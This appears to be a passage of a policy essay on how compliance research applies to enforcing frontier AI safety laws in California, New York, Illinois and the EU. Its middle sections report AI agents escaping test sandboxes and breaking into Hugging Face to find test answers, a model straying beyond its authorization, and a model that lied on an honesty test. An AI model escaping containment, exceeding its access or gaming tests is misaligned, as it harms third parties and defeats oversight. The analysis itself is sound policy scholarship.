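# Enforcing safety rules on frontier AI developers: what the evidence on why firms comply supports

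## What compliance means and why firms comply

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Until recently they were accountable for safety mostly to themselves. California changed that with the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, and the European Union imposes its own duties on companies that provide such models. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, which is their plan for assessing and reducing severe risks from their models.

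Officials who want companies to obey safety rules can persuade them, warn them, fine them or take away their permission to operate. So far there is very little direct evidence from AI on which of these measures make a company fulfill a rule's purpose rather than just file the paperwork. Most of what researchers know about compliance comes from studying factories, farms and taxpayers.

### Substantive, symbolic and creative compliance

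SB 53 is meant to produce evidence about AI risks, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a guide to putting the law into practice. This purpose is easy to overlook because so much of the law concerns documents. Companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the companies' claims.

Substantive compliance means doing what a rule is meant to achieve. In September 2026, OpenAI scrapped the release of a new model in its Astra line because, in the company's words, the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorization (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*). Safety rules are meant to get developers to hold back a model when testing finds a fault, as OpenAI did here. But the law may not have influenced the decision, since OpenAI may simply have feared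 angry customers.

Symbolic compliance means adopting policies and documents that look like compliance but change little in practice. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accuses OpenAI of something close to this. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. For most of them it sets out three tiers of increasing risk. OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for either model. The company told Fortune it was confident that it complied. It had also assessed both models under an older internal policy, but the Midas Project objects that this policy has no category for loss of control.

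The framework gives OpenAI some discretion over its use of tiers. The company promises to use them "where appropriate and practicable", sets none for manipulation, and calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory. Yet it also says that it reviews the tiers for each category before accepting a risk and documents the results. OpenAI may have skipped this review, or it may have done the review without disclosing the results. Outsiders cannot tell which, and that is a poor result for a law meant to generate evidence.

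Creative compliance means keeping to the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. A possible case is OpenAI's release of GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026. It was the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating obliged OpenAI to add safeguards against a model that deceives people or sabotages safety research. OpenAI released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company called its own wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only if the model could also work alone over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not, but conceded that it had no definitive test for that ability. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the text did not look ambiguous at all.

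OpenAI complied with its rule if its own reading is correct, but broke it if Calvin's is. Creative compliance falls between these two cases, when a firm adopts a reading that fits the rule's wording but conflicts with its purpose. The weak point in OpenAI's position is that it left out a precaution on the grounds that a model lacked an ability no one could measure well.

These laws also let a company write the rules it must then keep, so it can comply by writing easy ones. This is rarer in older fields of regulation. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, Gallagher describes how Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. The framework was thinner than the company's voluntary policy and attached no binding precautions to its risk tiers. Gallagher argues that an auditor would probably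 find that Anthropic followed it, because it was so easy to follow. In fairness to Anthropic, a law that turned every voluntary promise into a legal liability would fall hardest on whichever company had promised most. But thin promises are common across the industry, and when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published frameworks against 65 criteria, the median score on its four dimensions ranged from 16% to 21%. A developer could keep every word of such a document and reduce risk very little, though it could also do more than it promises.

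### Why firms comply

*Motivation for Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Winter and May, 2001) examines why Danish farmers comply with rules that protect the environment from farming. Farmers may have a calculated motive, weighing the cost of complying against the possible cost of a violation, a normative motive, which is a sense of duty, or a social motive, which is concern for their standing with other people. Duty and standing mattered as much as calculation. Compliance also depended on farmers' ability to follow the rules and on their knowledge of them, and that knowledge played a critical role.

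Parker and Nielsen (2017), in *Compliance*, use the same three motives in a checklist of fourteen questions for regulators. They divide duty into agreement with a particular rule and respect for the law in general. The distinction matters in AI because an executive who fears catastrophe from AI but despises state legislators has the first kind of duty without the second, and will follow a safety rule only as long as it seems sensible.

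Parker and Nielsen point out that the money, expertise and good management that make a firm able to comply make it equally able to game the law or fight the regulator. Frontier developers have plenty of all three, but they sometimes lack a method. OpenAI writes in its framework that it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess harmful manipulation, and a fine will not produce a test that researchers do not yet know how to build.

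In August 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, adopted a framework that ruled out releasing any model that lied at least half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, as Gallagher recounts, it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model that lied 71.9% of the time on the test. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the company's excuse that it did not expect people to use the model as a general assistant. The threshold contained no such exception, so xAI broke its own rule, although it did publish the score that showed this.

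Any of these motives could explain why the company published the score. A calculating company publishes because a leak would hurt it more than publishing would, or because it expects no penalty either way. A company with a sense of duty publishes because it thinks it owes users the truth. A company that cares about its standing publishes because its rivals do and outside researchers would notice if its score were missing. Whatever its motive, a company can publish a score only if its staff know how to run the test.

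Suppose a regulator wants the company to keep publishing and to stop releasing models that fail. Fines will work on a calculating company if it expects to be caught. They may do harm with a dutiful one, since Winter and May found that formal, rule-bound inspection helped up to a point but that coercion by inspectors could backfire. Fair treatment by the regulator matters for the same reason. Bad publicity works on a company that cares about its reputation, and a company that cannot run the test needs guidance and time. A regulator who misjudges the motive can do worse than waste effort, because persuasion lets the calculating company carry on as before and a heavy fine may lead the dutiful one to hire more lawyers.

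However, motives are hard to infer from conduct. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 in August 2026, a month after the company's models caused a security incident at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI may have been alarmed, wanted to repair its reputation, or thought that stricter rules would burden smaller rivals more. Very likely it had several of these motives.

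Officials often use a rule of thumb that 20% of firms will always comply, 5% will try to evade, and the other 75% will comply if they see the 5% punished. They credit it to Chester Bowles, an American price-control administrator of the 1940s. Coglianese, in *Building Better Compliance*, traced the saying to its source and found no systematic research behind it. Bowles had been describing motorists under wartime petrol rationing, and had given somewhat different figures. There are only a handful of frontier developers, so these percentages mean nothing for them anyway, and the regulator has to know each company.

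Better research supports the idea that fear and duty work together. In *Regulation and Compliance Motivations*, May found that both were important reasons for action, and that traditional regulation achieved more than a voluntary approach alone. Coglianese draws a similar lesson from a cross-national study by Neil Gunningham, Robert Kagan and Dorothy Thornton. The largest falls in pollution in the study's data, more than 80% for some discharges, followed from regulation, although the study is best known for showing that pressure from communities and activists changes how companies behave.

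### Deterrence and the four measures

Punishing a firm can deter it from breaking the rules again (specific deterrence) and can deter other firms that learn of the punishment (general deterrence). Both effects depend on what managers believe about the size of the penalty and the chance of getting caught. Parker and Nielsen stress that a heavy penalty changes nothing if managers have never heard of it or think detection is unlikely.

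The evidence for either effect on companies is weaker than one might expect. Coglianese cites a study in which Dorothy Lund and Natasha Sarin examined nearly 275 companies that American prosecutors pursued between 2001 and 2018. The repeat offenders tended to be larger firms whose fines had been small relative to their assets or revenue. This is consistent with small fines failing to deter, but larger firms also have more employees who might break the law.

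In a study of general deterrence, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan asked managers about an environmental penalty against another firm in their own state and industry. Only about 40% had heard of it. The managers who knew most about enforcement were no more likely than the rest to report having taken steps to improve compliance. Awareness would hardly be a problem in frontier AI, since every developer would quickly learn of a rival's fine. But the survey gives little reason to be confident that any of them would then change its conduct.

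The four measures are these:

- Persuasion: the regulator explains, advises and negotiates, and relies on the company's willingness to act.
- Warnings: the regulator tells a company that it is in breach and what will follow if it does not put the matter right.
- Fines: the company pays money for a violation.
- Licence withdrawal: an authority ends or limits a company's permission to train, run or sell a model, which includes ordering a recall.

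In responsive regulation, the best-known theory of how to combine them, the regulator starts with persuasion and escalates only if the company does not respond.

### How to read the evidence

Coglianese describes regulation as a sequence in which officials make and enforce rules, companies change their behaviour, and conditions improve. Counts of fines and inspections measure only what the officials did, and a year without fines might mean that every company obeyed or that none did. Outcomes can mislead too. American air has become much cleaner over fifty years, but partly because heavy industry moved abroad.

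Outcomes are even less useful for frontier AI. SB 53 targets catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. These are so rare that researchers cannot tell from a year without one whether the law is working, and will have to study how companies behave instead.

Randomised experiments give the strongest evidence of cause. Researchers assign treatments at random, so any later difference between the groups comes from the treatment or from chance. Erekalo, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral responses to regulatory push and market pull instruments*, randomly assigned 251 Danish farmers to a tax on conventional farming, a higher price for climate-friendly produce, or neither, and observed how they divided their land. This design isolates the tax's effect on the decision, but the farmers made their choices in an experiment,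 without facing an inspector. Winter and May studied farmers' dealings with real inspectors, but their evidence about cause is less certain. Coercion may have made farmers defiant, or inspectors may have become coercive with farmers who were already defiant.

Regulators can also choose whom to inspect at random. About twenty years ago the US Environmental Protection Agency picked one important rule each for air, water and hazardous waste, and inspected several hundred randomly chosen facilities. Between 35% and slightly more than 60% were in violation, depending on the rule. Random inspections show how common violations are, which regulators cannot learn by inspecting only suspects, but they cannot show why the violations happen.

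Natural experiments rely on an accident of law or geography instead of random assignment. A state might tighten its penalties while its neighbour does not, and a researcher can then compare similar plants on either side of the border. The comparison is less reliable the more the plants differ in other ways. It is hard to see where researchers would find an unaffected comparison group in frontier AI, because a few companies sell the same models nearly everywhere. OpenAI, for example, wrote one framework to satisfy both California and the European Union.

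Surveys and interviews are the most direct way to study motives. Parker and Nielsen recommend starting with interviews to discover the obstacles to compliance, then surveying a large representative sample to learn how common each one is. Both methods depend on what managers are willing to admit, and a manager who complied out of fear may well remember acting on principle.

Even a sound finding may not apply outside the industry that produced it. *When Social Norms and Pressures Are Not Enough* (Thornton, Kagan and Gunningham 2009) examined the pressures that earlier research had found to influence firms, and found them insufficient in trucking. A frontier developer differs from a farm or a chemical plant even more than a trucking firm does. Ignorance of the rules, which was so important among Danish farmers, can hardly explain much noncompliance at companies with large legal departments.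 An average over hundreds of plants is a poor guide to five or six companies, any one of which may be the exception. A plant inspector measures a discharge against a limit that somebody else set, while SB 53 lets the developer write the standard and choose most of the tests. Findings about how people respond to threats, reasons and fair treatment are more likely to apply, because a small number of people still decide whether a model goes on sale.

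## What the law asks of frontier developers and who can enforce it

The New York and Illinois laws follow California's SB 53 closely. The EU's rules are one chapter of the much longer AI Act, and they give the regulator far stronger powers than any of the states has.

| Law | Covers | Main duties | Enforcer | Highest sanction | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; fullest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Attorney General | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
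| RAISE Act (New York) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operated in the state | As in California, but with incident reports within 72 hours; file a disclosure statement | Attorney General; a new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Same thresholds | As in New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Attorney General; the state emergency management agency | Same as New York | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
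| AI Act, rules for general-purpose models (EU) | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Document the model; for systemic risk, also test it, reduce risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure | European Commission, through its AI Office | Recall of the model; fines up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |

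### The state laws

An operation is one arithmetic step in training, and 10²⁶ is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. The count includes later fine-tuning, according to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. Any company above 10²⁶ operations must publish basic facts about each new model and report critical safety incidents. The heavier duties start at $500 million in revenue. The penalties start there too, because the section of SB 53 that sets fines mentions only large developers. A company below that revenue with a very powerful model could therefore hide an incident in breach of SB 53 without risking a fine under it.

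SB 53 requires a large developer's safety framework to cover ten topics, including how the company decides that a capability has become dangerous, what precautions it then takes, how it uses outside assessors, and how it handles risks from using its own models internally. The company decides what the framework says on each topic. It may also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. This seems to let a developer work under changed rules for up to a month before anyone outside the company knows.

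Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. These summaries are confidential, and so are incident reports. The office reviews the incident reports and will publish anonymised information about them every year from 2027, but SB 53 gives it no power to fine anyone. Only the Attorney General can seek a penalty, in court, and only for four violations: failing to publish or send a required document, making a false or misleading statement about risk or compliance, failing to report an incident, and failing to follow the company's own framework.

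A California Assembly analysis lists amendments that weakened the bill by cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, excusing misleading statements made reasonably and in good faith, and limiting some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. New York lawmakers also cut their maximum penalties, from $10 million to $1 million and from $30 million to $3 million, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that just reaches the revenue threshold, and much less for the biggest developers.

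*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey's comparison of the three state laws for the American Enterprise Institute, defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The pace of change is a good reason to let companies write their own precautions, but a weaker reason to have nobody check them, since a regulator can verify that a company followed its precautions without having written them.

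New York went a little further than California on this. Its law creates an office inside the Department of Financial Services with broad power to make rules, including extra reporting requirements. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists only the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so the requirement works more like a business registration than a licence. If a company fails to file, the office can charge it $1,000 a day plus the fees it owes, after notice and a hearing. A company that never filed would pay $365,000 a year in penalties, a trivial sum for any firm the rule covers.

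Illinois copied the disclosure statement and added an audit requirement that the other two states lack. From 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check whether it has followed the law's framework requirements. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor must know frontier model safety, neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor reports any material deviations, and the company must publish a redacted copy within 30 days and send it to the state. A company that writes a lenient framework and follows it can therefore still pass the audit.

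### The EU's powers

The AI Act puts documentation and copyright duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU, with some exemptions for open-source models. It classifies models capable enough to cause large-scale harm across the EU as carrying "systemic risk", and their providers must also test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk above a compute threshold that is a tenth of the American one, regardless of the provider's revenue. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

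The Commission's main powers come in this order in the Act:

1. **Information requests (Article 91).** The Commission can demand the documents a provider has to keep, and any further information it needs to judge compliance. It must state the purpose, set a deadline and mention the fines for wrong or misleading answers.
2. **Evaluation and access (Article 92).** If the answers are not enough, or if the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including access to source code.
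3. **Orders to restrict, withdraw or recall (Article 93).** The Commission can require a provider to comply with its duties or, when an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, to reduce that risk. It can also require the provider to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it.
4. **Fines (Article 101).** The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or negligently, and also one that ignores an information request, refuses access or disregards a measure under Article 93. It must first share its preliminary findings and let the provider respond.

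The numbering is a poor guide to severity. For a company whose business depends on one or two models, a recall could cost far more than a fine, and the Act does not require the Commission to impose a fine first. The recall also depends on the fine, because Article 93 has the Commission "requesting" measures, and a provider that disregards the request faces a fine. A rich enough company could in theory pay and keep selling a recalled model, though it would be openly defying its regulator in one of its largest markets.

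Before asking for information, access or corrective measures, the AI Office may take a gentler route and open what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers in that dialogue to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter without a formal finding against the provider.

So far, as far as is publicly known, the Commission has used only the mildest of these powers, which is to request information. It sent its first requests in August 2026, the month it gained the power to enforce the rules. Reports differ on which companies received them, so it is unclear which developers the AI Office is examining. A request does not imply wrongdoing. In September the Commission reminded providers that it can recall models, a power it already had under Article 93. No fine or recall under these rules is publicly known.

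### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project's February 2026 complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex was the first public test of SB 53. OpenAI denied breaking the law, based on its own interpretation of its framework.

The company told Nolan that the model had gone through its full testing and governance process. It said proxy tests had shown no ability to work alone over long periods, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model already led the world on benchmarks of autonomous work. It also argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear wording before the release. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little.

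Under SB 53, a company that wrongly claims to have followed its framework has a defence if it made the claim reasonably and in good faith, but there is no such defence for failing to follow the framework itself. If OpenAI misread its own framework, its public denial may have been lawful while the release was not.

Only a judge can settle which reading is right. SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to issue a binding interpretation. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it would neither confirm nor deny any investigation, and no penalty under SB 53 is publicly known, so other developers cannot tell how strictly the state will interpret their own promises.

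### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its experimental models could hack when AI agents running on them escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to carry out a task with little human direction. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part, according to California, and that the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face concluded that the agents had been looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. They gained access to five customer datasets, and Hugging Face found no other effect on customers' material.

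OpenAI made the incident public on July 21. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), SB 53 did not prompt OpenAI's announcement, because the state said the hack fell below the law's reporting threshold.

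The definitions in the statute go a long way to explain why. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, tampers with or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

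OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents, but the attack caused no known death or injury, and the exposure of five datasets falls far short of the $1 billion in damage that would count as a catastrophe. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the rule on deceptive models applied. The agents got past controls meant to keep them off the internet, and the exception for tests might not apply because the test measured hacking, not deception. But the state would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI, when they may only have found a gap in its defences, and that their conduct made a catastrophe materially more likely.

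The gap results from lawmakers' choices. The Assembly's amendments had tied some kinds of incident to actual harm, and Governor Gavin Newsom had earlier vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, told Pho that this was a mistake. OpenAI has asked for SB 53 to be strengthened. Its proposal would extend the law to models in training and evaluation, and would cover conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose that organisation's confidential information. That describes the Hugging Face attack well, but it would leave out an escape that damaged only OpenAI's own systems. For such escapes, the company suggested stronger security throughout a model's development.

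### California's suit against OpenAI

Attorney General Rob Bonta could act without a breach of SB 53 because the statute leaves companies' duties under other laws untouched. He opened a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena for evidence on September 30 (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On November 16 he sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court under two older and much broader laws. The Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and public nuisance law covers harm to rights that a whole community shares.

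The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them without the safeguards it puts on released products, and ignored or missed signs over several weeks that agents had escaped. It says OpenAI learned it had lost control only days after the attack, when Hugging Face told the company about it. The state also alleges similar attacks on other targets, including foreign government databases of health information, and an attack in which agents gained administrator access to critical systems at OpenAI itself. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested models securely and under close watch, which the state calls misleading. No court has ruled on these allegations.

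In its complaint, the state says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the state also alleges the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. If both numbers count the same kind of event, OpenAI disclosed at most about a third of them. But a company could define a loss of control more broadly when it answers a subpoena than when it publishes a report, so they may not. SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to publish the rest, because even the incidents it covers are reported to the state in confidence. The gap matters for the deception claim, which would require a court to decide what OpenAI had led people to believe.

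The state also alleges that OpenAI obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about.

OpenAI rejects this account. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI lab has found (Boone 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He said that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the Attorney General and would continue to. The company also pointed to a detailed technical report, a separate independent report that it commissioned, notices to affected organisations and stronger safeguards across its research systems (Smalley 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). The escapes at Anthropic and Meta support OpenAI's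 point that the problem is common, but they do not address the charge that OpenAI misled people about it.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and remove the danger to the public, return money or property it obtained improperly, and give up any profits from the violations. He also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation per defendant, the two defendants' penalties would total $400,000, less than the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Counting each misled user as a violation would produce a far larger total. The orders probably matter more to the state than the penalties. SB 53's enforcement section provides only for fines, whereas a judge in this suit could order OpenAI to run its tests in a particular way.

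By early December there seemed to be no press reports of a formal answer from OpenAI or of any ruling. The case may take years, and it may settle without a ruling on whether the allegations were true.

### The missing middle steps

A factory regulator can usually inspect, issue a formal warning, order a repair by a certain date, or charge a daily fine until the firm complies, all before resorting to a lawsuit. Regulators of frontier AI have only some of these options.

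California has the fewest enforcement powers. SB 53 creates no inspections or audits, no formal notice of violation and no power to order a correction. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), published by the advocacy group ARI soon after the law passed, argues that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and so depends on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, who are friendlier to the law, also want California to strengthen outside assessment and make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. In the nearly four months between OpenAI's announcement of the Hugging Face attack and the suit, SB 53 gave the state no way to make the company bring in an outside auditor or submit a plan for safer testing.

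New York's new office can make rules, so it could tell developers in advance how to interpret a vague duty. That might have prevented a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex. Its daily fine applies only to missing paperwork. Morrison Foerster describes no intermediate step for a broken safety promise before the Attorney General seeks penalties. Illinois will have regular audits, but the firm mentions no order that follows an unfavorable audit. The company publishes the result, and the state must then choose between accepting it and going to court. None of the three laws provides for ordering a model off the market, and Congress has not passed the bills that would create federal licensing.

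The EU has most of the intermediate enforcement measures: structured dialogue, demands for information, its own evaluations, binding commitments and orders to reduce a risk. It lacks a formal warning as a separate step, and the Act itself does not require a yearly outside audit, as Illinois does. Article 101 also does not provide for fines that accumulate daily while a provider delays. If a provider stalls over an information request, the Commission can keep talking, try to conduct its own evaluation of the model, or begin proceedings for a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover.

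## What frontier developers gain and lose by complying

Filing a safety framework or a disclosure statement costs a frontier developer very little. Complying is much more expensive when the company's own tests suggest that it should hold a model back, because every week of delay reduces sales and may let a rival get ahead. Penalties are only one of the things the company weighs when deciding whether to delay.

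### The pull of an early release

A model is worth most to its developer while it is better than rivals' models, and a three-month delay may be enough to lose that lead. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower development and warned that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom that makes AI's risks worse. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped a training sandbox. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the company said the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

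Existing spending commitments add to the pressure. Anthropic went public on November 19, 2026, and its securities filing that month disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. A company can meet commitments of that size only if its revenue keeps growing fast, which requires new models. Anthropic's public shareholders have almost no control over the company, but they can sell their shares, and a falling share price makes it harder to raise more money.

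Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is genuinely worried about safety but argues that his commercial ambitions come first, since he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Going public is weak evidence for this, because a company that hoped to set an example on safety while leading the field would also need the capital.

### What a developer gets for complying

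Amodei's answer to the race to the bottom is a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He gives no figures and is describing his own company's strategy, but the mechanism is plausible in a field where a few thousand people have the rarest skills. Some of those people clearly care about responsible practices. Constantin lists a July 2026 call from 1,134 staff at OpenAI and other developers among the forerunners of OpenAI's latest proposal.

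Customers reward some kinds of safety more than others. A business that runs its accounts through an AI agent wants the agent to stay within its instructions, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to scrap the Astra model that strayed from them. The same business loses nothing if the model could also help a stranger make a weapon. The need to keep customers' trust therefore protects the public best against faults that customers would notice themselves.

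Government contracts give developers a second commercial reason to comply. A government can stop buying from a developer that breaks its rules without first winning a case in court. This threat is weaker if only two or three companies can supply what the government wants.

Liability should matter more as models become more dangerous, and California's suit against OpenAI shows that a state can rely on older laws when its AI statute does not apply. But liability is weakest against the largest harms, because a company cannot lose more than it owns and so does not factor in damage beyond that amount.

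A company that fears stricter law may behave well to show that it is unnecessary. Its leaders may also turn to politics, and donations may cost a wealthy company less than precautions. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI executives were leading lobbying through Leading the Future, a political action committee that favours industry-friendly policies, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was its biggest donor.

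### The assurance problem

Two developers may both race even if each would prefer that both be careful. The table gives invented payoffs, with firm A's first in each pair.

| | B takes precautions | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A takes precautions | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by taking precautions if it is sure that B will take them (a payoff of 4 instead of 3), and by racing if it is sure that B will race (2 instead of 1). Game theorists call this an assurance problem because each firm would take precautions if it could be sure that the other would too.

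Suppose A thinks there is a probability *p* that B will be careful. Precautions are then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*, so precautions are the better choice if *p* is above one half. A fine that took half a point from a racing firm's payoff would lower this threshold to one quarter, and would also give A more reason to expect B to be careful. Additional rivals raise the threshold. If A gets the lower payoffs whenever even one rival races, then without a fine, a developer with four rivals that decide independently has to think each of them at least 84% likely to be careful.

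The result depends on a firm getting only 3 points for racing against a careful rival. If it got 5, each firm would race whatever it expected the other to do, and reassurance would not help. Only a penalty of more than one point would then make both firms careful.

Developers say they face the first situation. On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved, and a developer would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI argued that cautious companies would fall behind without common rules. Amodei had made much the same argument in September, writing that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

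OpenAI suggested perplexity as a yardstick. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. "Loss" is the same quantity on another scale. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's scores the week before. He admitted that this gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Anthropic responded on December 4. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) included the company's own loss curve and an offer to work on shared measures.

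This is how firms in an assurance problem ought to begin, each giving up a little so that the other will follow. But publishing a curve is a much smaller sacrifice than holding back a model, and the two companies do not agree on the measure. Kaplan objects that loss misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He adds that using it would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that loss does not capture. OpenAI's own numbers support him. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, scored about the same, so a limit on perplexity would have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates from openly published models that such a cap could at most halve the speed of progress, if the result holds for the leading companies. A cap that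 allows so much progress gives a developer little assurance about its rivals.

Some precautions make sense for a company even without assurance that its rivals will take them too. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its security and the model's alignment. The company will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. According to the table, a firm that expects its rival to race would do neither. Perhaps Anthropic expected others to follow, but better security also protects its most valuable property from theft. The assurance problem applies to precautions that hurt a company more than they help it.

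Sceptics read all this as self-interest. Karpf argues that Amodei's September proposals all benefit Anthropic, would make rivals adopt practices it already has, and can be revised whenever they get in its way. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls OpenAI's post a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Constantin notes that the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

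Both firms in the table gain from a binding rule and would ask for one out of self-interest alone, but that does not make their proposals insincere. A better test is whether a developer accepts a checker and a penalty that it cannot later remove. OpenAI's post does not pass this test. Amodei's November essay does somewhat better, since it calls for legislation that includes audits and outside evaluators working inside each company. Karpf had objected to the earlier, voluntary version of that idea, arguing that banks have supervisors on their premises only because governments require it, and that evaluators who depend on the industry for their pay or their next job will not stay independent.

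Developers could not easily agree on a common safety rule among themselves. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. A regulator that enforces one rule on every developer would avoid this problem.

### Pulp mills and their neighbours

Developers talk about reputation more than any other motive, and the best-known test of it comes from the pulp industry. *Social Licence and Environmental Protection* (Gunningham, Kagan and Thornton, 2002) examined 14 pulp mills in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The mills all used the same production technology and faced similar technical problems, but their neighbours differed. The researchers conducted about 70 interviews, mostly with managers but also with regulators and activists. Pulp was a hard test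 of the reputation motive because competition was fierce, profits were intermittent and greener mills struggled to win extra customers.

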